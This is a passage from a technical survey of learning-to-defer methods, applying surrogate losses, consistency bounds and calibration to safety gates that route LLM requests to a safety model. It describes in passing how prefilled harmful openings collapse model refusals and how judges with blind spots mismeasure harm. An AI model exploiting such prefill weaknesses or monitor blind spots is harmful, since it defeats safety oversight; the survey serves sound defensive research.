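and the shares must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little share from one option to another can't lower the loss, so the ratio of weight to share must be the same for every option: $\eta_i/p_i=a/p_\perp=\mu$ for some number $\mu$. Hence $p_i=\eta_i/\mu$ and $p_\perp=a/\mu$. The label probabilities sum to 1, so all the shares together sum to $(1+a)/\mu$, and $\mu$ must equal $1+a$. The result is

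$$p_i^*=\frac{\eta_i}{1+a},\qquad p_\perp^*=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so the system defers exactly when $a\ge\max_i\eta_i$, which is the optimal rule when there is no penalty for deferring. If three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the label shares are about 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06. Deferral has the largest share, about 0.44, so the system defers.

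Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, replace the softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no questions. Let $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is small when $z$ is large and positive. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{OvA}}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\phi(g_\perp)+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\phi(-g_\perp).$$

The one-vs-all loss raises the correct label's score and lowers all other label scores. It raises the deferral score when the expert is right and lowers it when the expert is wrong. The expected loss is minimized at $g_k=\log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}$ for each label and $g_\perp=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ for deferral. Both formulas apply the same increasing function, to $\eta_k$ and $a$ respectively, so comparing the scores gives the same optimal rule. The expert's accuracy is also easier to read off the deferral score because that score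 has its own separate minimum.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also estimates the label probabilities and each expert's accuracy separately. Its decoupled loss reaches the minimum only when all these estimates are correct, and the excess deferral loss is at most a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert that was perfect on the first $k$ classes and guessed on the rest. Averaged over $k$, the system was 1.01 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that trained separate models of the classifier's and the expert's confidence and compared the two. In another test, the simulated expert drew its answers from crowdworkers' labels and was right about 95.2% of the time. The system reached 96.29% accuracy with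 the new loss, against 95.09% for the confidence baseline, and deferred about 48% of the images, against about 21%. Deferral carried no penalty in this test, so the loss did not discourage unneeded deferrals.

### When the class of functions is limited

In practice, a gate comes from a limited class, such as linear functions or networks of a fixed size, so a consistent loss can still lead to a poor gate. Mozannar and Sontag showed this with synthetic inputs from two groups. The expert handled the first group as well as possible, and a linear classifier could not fit both, so the classifier should have focused on the second. Over 200 trials, the consistent loss only matched the confidence baseline. A modified loss that dropped the label term whenever the expert was right beat the baseline by 6.4 points on average, but Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is no longer Bayes-consistent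 after this change.

This happens because, when the expert is right, $L_{\text{CE}}$ equals $-\log p_y-\log p_\perp$. The two shares sum to at most 1, so the loss is never below $2\log 2\approx 1.39$. If the system defers with near certainty, $p_y is tiny and the loss is large, so training keeps adjusting the classifier to inputs it will never have to handle. A very flexible network can fit these inputs without harming its other predictions, but a linear function can't.

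Linear functions have a second problem. Narasimhan and colleagues derived the best deferral score for given label scores, and for $L_{\text{CE}}$ it is $\log\sum_k e^{g_k}+\log a$. This expression generally isn't linear in the input, even if all the label scores are, so a linear model cannot represent it. The best deferral score under the one-vs-all loss doesn't depend on the label scores.

A more useful property for a limited class is *realizable consistency*. Suppose that some classifier and rejector in the class have zero deferral loss. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if minimising it within that class always finds a pair with zero deferral loss. Mozannar and colleagues proved that their *RealizableSurrogate* has this property:

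$$L_{\text{RS}}=-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\perp\big).$$

When the expert is right, a large share for either the correct label or "defer" is enough to make the surrogate loss small. The proof assumes that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the same class, as with linear functions and many neural networks. Multiplying the scores of a perfect pair by ever larger numbers drives the surrogate loss to zero, so its minimum is zero. The deferral loss never exceeds the surrogate loss, so it is also zero at that minimum.

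However, $L_{\text{RS}}$ is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum. A convex loss with the same guarantee for linear pairs would contradict the hardness theorem. Gradient descent still reached zero training error in the synthetic experiments.

Mozannar and colleagues also compared the losses on a range of datasets. The table shows some of the test accuracies, in per cent. "Mixture of experts" is a loss based on the work of Madras and colleagues. It is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent. "Confidence threshold" uses only the classifier's confidence.

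| Dataset | Realizable-Surrogate | "Defer" class | One-vs-all | Mixture of experts | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 88.2 |
| Synthetic, no perfect pair | 87.9 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10, expert perfect on 5 classes | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-16H, highest noise | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 60.4 | 75.6 |

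The first row agrees with the theory, since the two realizable-consistent losses did far better than the others when a perfect pair existed. Realizable consistency alone is not enough, though, because the mixture-of-experts loss did very badly on the CIFAR-10 task. The simple confidence threshold came first by a small margin on the hate-speech data and at three of the four noise levels of ImageNet-16H. The researchers recommend trying a comparison of confidence scores before any of the newer losses. Their results for RealizableSurrogate come from a version mixed with ordinary cross-entropy. The mixing helped on real data but removed the realizable guarantee.

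It remained unknown whether a loss could be both realizable-consistent and Bayes-consistent until Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved in 2024 that RealizableSurrogate is both when costs count errors. They placed it in a larger family,

$$c\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\perp),$$

where $c$ is the cost of deferring, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\Psi$ is a decreasing function. Choosing $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ gives RealizableSurrogate up to a constant factor, but its proof of Bayes-consistency doesn't extend to general costs. With $\Psi(t)=1-t$, both properties hold for any bounded cost of deferral. In tests on three real datasets, the best member of the family beat Mozannar and Sontag's loss by between 0.5 and 0.6 points, with only three runs per method and standard deviations of a similar size.

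This conflict between a convex loss and a realizable one disappears when the two language models are fixed. Mao and colleagues proved that the two-stage logistic loss is realizable-consistent, and it is also convex for a linear gate. Only one boundary has to be learned, so the overlap of two half-spaces no longer arises. The guarantee still assumes that a perfect gate exists. For every request, at least one model must give a zero-loss answer, and the gate must be able to select that model. A jailbreak that works on both models violates this assumption.

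### Bounds for the functions actually trained

Bayes-consistency describes only a limit. It gives no information about a gate whose surrogate loss is merely close to the minimum. An *H-consistency bound*, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of functions in use, fills this gap. It has the form

$$\mathcal{E}_D(h)-\mathcal{E}_D^*(\mathcal{H})+\mathcal{M}_D(\mathcal{H})\le\Gamma\big(\mathcal{E}_S(h)-\mathcal{E}_S^*(\mathcal{H})+\mathcal{M}_S(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

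for every function $h$ in the class and every distribution of inputs. Here $\mathcal{E}^*(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest expected loss within the class, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$.

The term $\mathcal{M}$ is the *minimizability gap*, which compares the best single function in the class with an imaginary system that could use a different function from the class for each input. The gap is zero for the class of all functions and usually positive for a limited one. If the surrogate's gap is large, the right side stays large however well training goes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, proved bounds of this form for a family that includes the "defer"-class loss. For the logistic version with $n_e$ experts and no gap, the excess deferral loss is at most $\sqrt2\,(n_e+1)$ times the square root of the excess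 surrogate loss.

In ordinary classification, an H-consistency bound implies realizable consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong showed in 2024 that this doesn't hold for deferral, because the gap can remain even when a perfect pair exists. For example, the "defer"-class loss has an H-consistency bound but fails on the synthetic data with a perfect linear pair.

The two-stage bound in Mao and colleagues (2025) divides by the sum of the lowest possible costs of the two models. For a safety gate this sum is often zero, because both answers can be safe and helpful, and the bound for the logistic loss is then empty. A direct calculation avoids the problem. If the gate picks the wrong model for a request, its expected surrogate loss is at least as high as at $r=0$, where the excess is at least

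$$\frac{(C_0-C_1)^2}{2(C_0+C_1)}.$$

The wrong choice itself costs $|C_0-C_1|$. Averaging over requests with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{excess deferral loss}\le\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}[c_0+c_1]\times\text{excess surrogate loss}},$$

where both excesses are relative to the best function of any kind. Only the average total cost enters, so a very high cost for rare harms does less damage to the bound than one might fear.

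The surrogate loss still has to be very close to its minimum for the bound to be useful. If the three example requests each make up a third of the traffic, $\mathbb{E}[c_0+c_1]$ is 1.85, and the best gate saves about 0.117 per request compared with never deferring. Guaranteeing a gate within 0.02 of the best requires a surrogate loss within about 0.0001 of its minimum. On these three requests, though, any gate whose surrogate loss is within 0.003 of the minimum would choose correctly every time. The general bound is looser because it also has to cover requests where the two models are almost tied.

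Mao and colleagues proved better bounds for when near-ties are rare. As this condition becomes stricter, the bound changes from a square root to linear, so that halving the excess surrogate loss also halves the bound on excess deferral loss. Safety gates may not meet the condition, because if the safety model is as able as the primary one, the two answers to most ordinary requests will have nearly the same loss. These near-ties can also make the deferral rate unpredictable.

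In one of the same paper's experiments, on images of house numbers, a model trained with an older loss deferred 21% of inputs and reached 95.78% accuracy, while one trained with a new loss deferred 73% and reached 96.08%. An operator would notice the difference in deferral rates far more than the 0.3 points of accuracy, so the costs should include whatever makes an unneeded deferral undesirable.

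*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) calls a 2025 analysis the most general so far. That analysis covers Bayes-consistency, realizable consistency and H-consistency bounds, for both joint and two-stage training. This description matches the results of Mao and colleagues.

### Underfitting when deferral has a fee

A loss can have the right minimum and still train badly, as happened when researchers added a fixed cost $f$ for using the expert. The version of the "defer"-class loss that Narasimhan and colleagues analysed weights the logarithm of each option's share by the highest possible cost minus that option's cost. With the added cost, deferring to an expert who turns out to be wrong costs $1+f$, the new maximum. A wrong label costs 1, so its weight rises from zero to $f$, and the best share for label $k$ becomes proportional to $\eta_k+f$.

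The fee doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so the loss stays consistent. But suppose there are 100 labels, the fee is 0.1 and the correct label is certain. The correct label should then get $1.1/11$, or 10%, of the total share that goes to labels, and each wrong one about 0.9%. Without the fee, the correct label should get all of it. A network trained with the fee has to learn a much smaller difference, so a modest error can put a wrong label first.

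On CIFAR-100, Narasimhan and colleagues found that the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label shrank as the fee rose. The one-vs-all loss had the same weakness, with confidence dropping sharply as soon as the fee was above zero. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that the flattening grows with the number of classes and makes the classifier more likely to choose a wrong label over the best one.

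Narasimhan and colleagues state that this problem is absent when there is no fee or when the expert is perfect, so a good expert alone doesn't cause it. A perfect expert costs only the fee. As long as the fee is below 1, a wrong label still has the highest cost, so its weight returns to zero. Their method trains without the fee and adds it afterwards, either by shifting the deferral threshold or by training a separate rejector. Liu and colleagues instead use intermediate training results to remove the unwanted term from the joint loss.

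RealizableSurrogate can leave the classifier undertrained for a different reason. When the expert is right, the loss can be low even if the classifier hasn't learned the correct label. Mozannar and colleagues therefore warn that the classifier may have a high error rate on the inputs it defers to the expert. A primary model trained this way would be a poor fallback if the safety model became unavailable.

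With two fixed models, neither problem can damage the primary model, but a related problem affects the gate. Adding the same amount to both models' costs moves the best score towards zero without changing which model is better. If 10 were added to the cost of each answer to the medication question, the best score would fall from 0.41 to about 0.03, and a small error in training could reverse the decision. Records on which both answers are harmful have a similar effect. With a penalty of 50 per harmful answer, each such record pulls the score towards zero with a total weight of about 100, even though the choice of model made no difference.

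The original cost-sensitive loss of Mozannar and Sontag avoids this, because its weights use the highest cost on the record itself. Applied to the two options "keep" and "defer", it becomes

$$(c_0-c_1)_+\log(1+e^{-r})+(c_1-c_0)_+\log(1+e^{r}),$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Records with equal costs drop out. Each of the others becomes an ordinary classification example that has the better model as its label and the difference in cost as its weight. The expected weights for deferring and keeping differ by exactly $C_0-C_1$, so the sign of the best score is still correct. For a gate that will meet many jailbreaks that work on both models, this version seems the better choice.

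### What consistency leaves open

Two consistent methods can differ widely in accuracy when data are limited. Mozannar and Sontag compared their own loss with a confidence baseline that is also consistent. With 2,000 training images, the baseline reached 62.33% accuracy, while their loss, which needs one network instead of two, reached 70.12%.

Rare harms make the shortage of data worse. In the medication example, the primary model's answer is harmful 2% of the time. There is a 13% chance that 100 graded answers include no harmful one, in which case keeping every such question would look best. Even with more data, the estimated average cost difference is noisy because a few records have a cost of 50. If the two models' failures are independent, an operator needs about 1,900 graded pairs for this one kind of question to reduce the standard error to half the size of the difference. A gate can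 share information between similar questions, but the theorems don't quantify how much this helps.

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) proves a consistency bound for a cost-sensitive loss designed for data in which some classes are rare. Such a loss can give rare examples more influence in training, but it can't make up for harmful answers the operator never collected.

A system with a low average loss can also have a high error rate for one group of users. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless posts in African-American English than other harmless posts. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert. The confidence baseline, which combined the two, had a gap of 0.449, and the consistent loss did not do significantly better.

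The guarantees also hold only for the distribution that produced the training records. If the mix of requests changes but each request keeps its expected costs, the best unrestricted gate stays the same. A limited gate may still get worse, because it was fitted most closely to the requests that were common during training. Updating either language model is more serious because it changes the expected costs, and so the best score for each request. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) treats deferral as a sequence of decisions with a changing set of experts and bounds the average excess loss over time, but the gate must keep receiving feedback on costs. None of these results protects a gate against people who choose inputs to mislead it.

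## Theory: from class labels to generated text

The training losses need a cost for each model's output on every training request. In classification, one correct label is enough to compute all of these costs. Once someone has labelled a photograph as a cat, people can use that label to score any classifier, including ones built later. A question about medication doses has no such label. Many answers would be acceptable and many would not, so someone has to judge each model's answer.

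A label on the request can't replace these judgements, because the same prompt can lead to a harmful answer from one model and a safe one from another. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) distinguishes a prompt label, which records whether the request is malicious, from an interaction label, which records whether the answer complied with a malicious intent. Training a gate to compare two models therefore requires interaction labels for both, and new ones whenever the operator replaces either model.

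The theorems apply to generated text almost unchanged. They require bounded costs, which are easy to arrange. For example, if harm has a cost of 50 and unhelpfulness a cost of 1, the total cost of any answer is at most 51. But the theorems also assume that the recorded costs are correct.

### Choosing a span of text

In *extractive question answering*, a model receives a question and a passage and has to mark the words in the passage that answer the question. This language task still has a correct label, namely the positions where the answer starts and ends. Montreuil and colleagues, whose study of query allocation appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, treat each end of the span as a classification problem. For end $i$, the primary model $g$ and expert $j$ have the costs

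$$c_0=\mathbb{1}[g^i(x)\neq y^i],\qquad c_j=\alpha_j\,\mathbb{1}[m_j^i(x)\neq y^i]+\beta_j.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ weights the expert's errors and $\beta_j$ is the cost of consulting it. The best gate again picks the model with the lowest expected cost, summed over the two ends. The surrogate loss weights each model by the total cost of the other models. With one expert and the logistic version, this surrogate is the two-stage loss applied once to each end.

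According to a corollary in the paper, a gate that sends the whole question to one model can add each model's scores for the start and end and pick the model with the highest sum. This can fail with the logistic loss, because each score is the logarithm of a cost ratio, so adding scores multiplies the ratios instead of adding the costs. Suppose the primary model is wrong half of the time at both the start and the end, while a free expert is wrong 10% of the time at the start and 95% at the end. The primary model has the lower total cost, 1.00 against 1.05. But the scores for deferral are $\log(0.5/0.1)\approx 1.61$ and $\log(0.5/0.95)\approx -0.64$, so their sum is positive and the gate defers. An operator who trained one gate on harm and another on helpfulness would make the same mistake by adding their scores, and could avoid it by adding the costs before training.

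The primary model in the experiments was a Llama model with one billion parameters, small enough for a phone, and the experts were two specialised question-answering models. The gate was 0.35% of the primary model's size. The system was about as accurate as a Llama model with eight billion parameters and used at most a quarter of the computation per unit of accuracy.

A comparison with three older routers is harder to interpret. It used the smaller specialist as the primary model and the larger one as the only expert. With no fee, all four methods gave exactly the right span for 84.2% of questions. With a fee of 0.25, the new gate's ratio of accuracy to cost was 12.16, against about 3.36 for the others. Sending every question to the expert would give a ratio of 0.842 to 0.25, or 3.37, so the older routers appear to have done that. If so, the result shows that the new gate responds to a fee,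 which is useful, but not that it is better at identifying which questions need the expert.

Span selection is much easier to score than free generation. One human annotation is enough to score every model's answer, a passage of 100 words contains only 5,050 possible spans, and the answer can't include anything that isn't in the passage. But the score is crude, because it penalizes ending an answer one word too late as much as ending it in the wrong paragraph.

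### A judge with unequal blind spots

For free text, suppose that the judge, whether a person or a model, detects a share $d_P$ of the primary model's harmful answers and a share $d_S$ of the safety model's. Training uses only the measured costs, so a consistent loss leads to a gate that defers when

$$w\,[d_P H_P(x)-d_S H_S(x)]>U_S(x)-U_P(x).$$

This rule is best only if both shares are 1. We return to the three invented requests, with a harm penalty of $w=50$ and a judge that detects every harmful answer from the primary model but misses half of those from the safety model.

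| Request | Primary model's cost | Safety model's true cost | Safety model's measured cost | Trained gate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Defer | Defer |
| Cleaning | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Keep | Keep |
| Disguised | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Defer | Keep |

The gate now defers the disguised request, at a loss of 0.45 each time. Its three decisions are the same as those from the simple threshold on the primary model's harm risk, so the operator gained nothing by collecting judgements of both models.

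If the three requests are equally common, the average true cost is about 0.92 with this gate, 0.88 with no deferral and 0.77 with the best gate. A test that relies on the same judge would hide the problem, because the gate would appear to reduce the average cost by 0.17. More training data makes the gate more likely to wrongly defer the disguised request. The two measured costs of that request differ by only 0.05, so a gate trained on few records might keep it by luck, but one trained on enough records will defer it.

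The judge's errors are easier to correct when it misses the same share of both models' harmful answers. If it missed half of them, the effect would be the same as halving the harm penalty to 25. The gate would then keep the medication question, which is worth deferring only when the penalty is above about 28. The operator could correct this by doubling the penalty. If the shares differ, the operator could count each detected harmful answer from the safety model twice, but this works only if the judge misses half of that model's harmful answers on every kind of request. To measure the miss rate, specialists would have to reread answers that the judge had passed. For the disguised request, about 1% of the safety model's passed answers would be harmful, so specialists would have to reread about 1,000 to find ten.

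False alarms can do as much damage, because safe answers are much more common than harmful ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the primary model's safe answers to the cleaning question and none of the safety model's, the primary model's measured cost would rise from 0.55 to about 1.05, and the gate would defer that question too.

Unequal blind spots could easily arise. A judge may overrate cautious-sounding answers, which are more common from a careful model. The operator may also have trained the safety model against the same guard model that now judges it. That training would mostly remove the harmful answers the guard model detects, so the remaining ones would tend to be those it misses.

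### Deferring part of an answer

A whole answer is a large unit to defer when only part of it is wrong. Rayan and Tewari give a loss for choosing a model at every token of an output of length $L$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\ell(y,\hat y_j)\,\mathbb{1}[r_j<0]+c_j\,\mathbb{1}[r_j\ge 0]\Big].$$

The first term is the loss from the primary model's token $\hat y_j$, $c_j$ is the cost of using the expert's token instead, and $r_j$ is the gate's score at that token. The surrogate replaces the two jumps with smooth curves, as in two-stage deferral.

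Some experts can't supply single tokens but can finish a partial output. For these, the one-time version has the loss

$$\sum_{j\in\mathcal J}\Big[\ell(y,\hat y_{<j})+\tilde c_j(x,\hat y_{<j},y)\Big]\mathbb{1}[r(x)=j],$$

where $\mathcal J$ is the set of permitted hand-over positions. The first term is the loss from what the primary model wrote before position $j$, and the second is the cost of having the expert complete that particular text. Mathematically, this is a choice among many experts, one for each position. Neighbouring positions give almost the same result, so Rayan and Tewari allow only some of them. In their experiments, permitting every position did not work best.

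The paper proves that both surrogates are Bayes-consistent when the two models stay fixed. The token-level theorem requires the expert's cost to stay above some positive number. The paper's summarisation experiment doesn't meet this condition, because an expert token has zero cost if it appears in the reference summary. Adding a small fixed cost to every expert token would satisfy it.

In that experiment, a small T5 language model wrote one-sentence news summaries and a larger T5 model was the expert. The score measured word overlap with a human-written summary. In a second experiment, a neural network planned a tour of 50 cities and an exact solver could complete it. The table shows how much each gate improved the overall trade-off between loss and the number of deferred tokens, relative to deferring at random.

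| Gate | Tours | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-output gate | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Trained one-time gate | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Best token-level confidence threshold | – | 5.5% |
| Trained token-level gate | – | 7.6% |
| Perfect gate | 100% | 15.5% |

The token-level gate achieved about half of the possible improvement on the summaries. The one-time gate's gain on this task is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 points over five runs of 100 examples. No whole-output gate did noticeably better than chance on the summaries, including one trained to predict when the expert would be more accurate. This result is discouraging for safety gates, which usually choose a model for the whole answer, although the two T5 models may have differed too little for the choice to matter.

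The token cost in this experiment was 1 if the word was missing from the reference summary and 0 if it was there. Harm has no comparable measure for single tokens. In dangerous instructions, nearly every word is harmless by itself, and whether a number is harmful depends on the sentence around it.

### Learning which model writes each token

An earlier method avoids token costs by learning from finished text. Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, treat the choice of model at each token as a hidden variable. If the gate calls the assistant model with probability $p_t$, the loss on the next token $X_t$ of a training text is

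$$-\log\big[(1-p_t)\,P_{\text{base}}(X_t)+p_t\,P_{\text{asst}}(X_t)\big].$$

Raising $p_t$ lowers this loss exactly when the assistant gives the actual next token a higher probability than the base model does. The gate therefore learns something like a delegation value for each token, without labels for which model should write it. The training text replaces the judge, since whatever it contains counts as right. An operator would need a large collection of answers that are already both safe and helpful to train a safety gate this way.

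The base model, which this training also updates, had seven billion parameters. On competition mathematics, it solved 7.6% of the problems after ordinary fine-tuning, and a specialised mathematics model with 34 billion parameters solved 6.3%. Together they solved 24.5%. The specialist had never learned to follow instructions, so it was most useful when it wrote only some of the tokens. In one failure, the assistant put a stray space inside the word "chopped" in a recipe, and the text then kept repeating the same pattern.

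Other work from 2024 combined a model that had only been pretrained with one trained to follow instructions. In *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (2024), a trained classifier chooses between them at each token. *Nudging* (2024) needs no training and inserts a word from a small aligned model whenever the larger model's best guess has less than a set probability. *TokenRouter* (2026), a system for running such methods efficiently, includes newer ones that use similar signals. One hands over low-confidence tokens, another hands over tokens on which the models are predicted to diverge, and a third uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. These signals detect uncertainty or disagreement, but a model can be quite certain of the next word in a harmful answer.

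Choosing the better token each time also doesn't guarantee the better text. Suppose the primary model's next token has a loss of 0 and the safety model's has a loss of 0.1, but the rest of the text will have a loss of 1 after the primary model's token, whichever model writes it, and 0 after the safety model's. A gate that compares only the next tokens picks the primary model's, for a total loss of 1 instead of 0.1. For example, in an answer about medication, the words "The maximum dose is" are harmless but commit whichever model writes next to giving a number.

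A gate could instead compare long-run values, meaning the expected quality of the finished text if every later token were the best possible one. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyse this approach in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*. If at least one model's next token is within $\Delta$ of the best value after every possible beginning, good or bad, an ideal gate loses at most $T\Delta$ over $T$ tokens. A shortfall of 0.001 per token could add up to 0.5 over 500 tokens. The researchers prove that if the condition holds only after good beginnings, no gate that relies on these values can guarantee a nearly optimal text, even when some sequence of choices would produce one. A token can have a high value because a perfect writer could continue well from it, even if neither available model can.

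Their solution is to let the gate, itself a language model, add its own log-probabilities to those of the model it selects. With three Llama models specialised in mathematics, coding and instructions, this method averaged 56.6% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for an earlier token-level method and 53.6% for a single model fine-tuned on the same data. But because the gate helps write the answer, an operator who used it for safety would have to test a third model for harmful outputs.

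### Continuing or starting afresh

When a gate switches to the safety model partway through an answer, the safety model can continue the text or start again. Continuing avoids discarding the text already generated, but the safety model must then work from a beginning it might never have written. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), whose method switches between a base model and its aligned version, warns that the receiving model may struggle with such an unfamiliar context.

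The danger is greatest when the beginning is already harmful, because safety training often teaches a model to refuse only at the start of its answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that refusal rates on harmful prompts fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models when the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer were already written. Inserting the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through the text restored refusals in well-aligned models, so those models could still detect the harm. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also helped, nearly tripling how strongly models avoided unsafe continuations between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SafeRI* (2026) trains a model on drafts cut off just before the first clearly risky token, followed by a short transition and a safe continuation.

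General ability is a poor guide to how well a model recovers from irrelevant text inserted into its reasoning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 models with reasoning about a different question. The average success rate fell to 74.9% on mathematics problems that every model had always solved without interruption. The model with the highest benchmark score recovered only 33.4% of the time, while one of the smallest recovered 98.4% of the time. These results are a reason to test a safety model on interrupted answers as well as fresh requests, although they don't measure safety, because the inserted text was irrelevant rather than harmful.

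Text from another model can also help. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last. On a test of following accumulated instructions, GPT-5-nano did 13 percentage points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that models can often build on another model's unfinished reasoning. This ability is a drawback if the safety model is safe because it is less capable. The primary model's draft may contain the knowledge that the safety model lacks, and continuing from it could defeat the purpose of the switch.

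Starting afresh avoids these problems if the safety model doesn't see the draft. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained a single model to discard an unsafe draft and begin again, with the draft still in its context. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 5.3% to 1.5%. The model restarted on about half of the safety prompts, far more often than the original model had answered unsafely, and the researchers acknowledge that some restarts were unnecessary. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word. The same guard model selected the training examples and judged the final answers, so any kind of harm it misses would be missing from both the training examples and the 1.5%.

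*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that discarding a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence, several pages in, is at fault. It trains a model to go back to a chosen point and replace the text from there. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on this kind of data did significantly worse on ordinary conversations than a standard one. It proposes a shorter signal that specifies the type of violation and how far to go back. In *CARE* (2025), a guard model triggers the backtracking. Allowing only one correction per answer reduced the delay but lowered quality by up to 8.5%.

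The safety model can also rewrite the draft. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared this with blocking the answer. Stricter blocking consistently reduced successful attacks, while the effect of rewriting depended more on the model.

The choice between continuing and restarting fits the cost rule. Let $z$ be the text so far, $C_S(x,z)$ the safety model's expected cost if it continues from $z$, $C_S(x)$ its expected cost if it starts afresh, and $D$ the cost of the delay and the discarded work. Harm in text that the user has already read counts equally in both cases, so it drops out. The safety model should continue when

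$$C_S(x,z)<C_S(x)+D.$$

For the medication question, a fresh answer from the safety model has a cost of 0.70. If the draft doubles the risk of harm to 0.008, the cost of continuing is 0.90, and restarting is better unless $D$ is above 0.20. If the draft also contains enough useful material to lower the chance of an unhelpful answer from 0.5 to 0.2, the cost of continuing falls to 0.60, so continuing is better.

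The records for training such a gate have to include the safety model's continuations of the primary model's drafts, because $\tilde c_j$ in the one-time loss measures those continuations. The continuations should start where the gate would hand over generation, because drafts that trigger the gate are worse than average. Making the gate more sensitive moves those points earlier, to drafts that the old records may not cover.

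## Measurement: whether the gate's scores are calibrated

A gate's output is a number, and an operator will want to read it as a probability. A harm score is *calibrated* if that reading is right. For example, the primary model should answer harmfully on 2% of all requests that have a score of 0.02. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the model's predictions into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share of correct predictions in it, and average the gaps:

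$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|.$$

Here bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions. If all predictions fall into one bin with an average confidence of 95%, and 80% of them are correct, the ECE is 15%.

### What a calibrated harm score leaves out

In the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated harm score is 0.02 for both the medication question and the disguised request, although the gate should defer only the first. The score contains no information about the safety model, and recalibrating it can't add any.

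A gate's scores can be calibrated without distinguishing riskier requests from safer ones. If the three example requests are equally common, a gate that gives every request the average risk of 1.67% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which requests to defer.

The gate needs a calibrated estimate of the advantage of deferring, which is the reduction in expected loss. Calibrated means that among requests with an estimated advantage of $v$, deferring reduces the loss by $v$ on average. The gate should then defer when the estimate is above zero, and no other rule based on this estimate alone has a lower expected loss.

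*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) estimates this kind of advantage for a large model over a small one. It calibrates both models' confidence on held-out data, then sorts the inputs into equal-sized bins by the small model's confidence. In each bin, it subtracts the small model's average confidence from the large model's, and the router uses these differences to choose a model. The estimated advantage can be too high in some bins, because a large model whose confidence is calibrated over all inputs can still be overconfident on inputs grouped by the small model's confidence. Counting the large model's actual errors in each bin would correct this.

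The bins can also be too coarse. If a safety gate put the medication question and the disguised request in one bin, the average loss would be 1.05 for the primary model and 1.10 for the safety model. The gate would keep both with the primary model, which would add 0.35 to the loss on each medication question compared with deferring it, even though the gate's estimate for the bin was correct.

Placing the threshold is a separate problem. If an operator defers the 5% of requests with the highest scores, only the order of the scores matters, and most recalibration methods preserve that order. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which tested models that screen web requests for attacks, found that recalibration changed no decisions under this kind of quota, except where it turned all of a model's scores into the same value.

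Calibration matters when the operator calculates the threshold from the penalties for different outcomes. With a harm penalty of 50 and a fixed refusal as the alternative, the system should refuse when the harm risk exceeds 0.019. If requests with a true risk of 0.02 get a score of 0.005, this threshold lets them all through. *UCCI* (2026) calibrates a small model's probability of error to set such a threshold, and proves when a threshold on that probability gives the lowest cost. An operator can also choose a threshold by testing several on graded held-out data, as methods with finite-sample guarantees do. This works even if the score is badly calibrated.

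### An expert who is right 150% of the time

Some training losses lead to scores that can't be probabilities at all. At the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's "defer"-class loss, the share for deferral is $s=a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the probability that the expert is right. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a=\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

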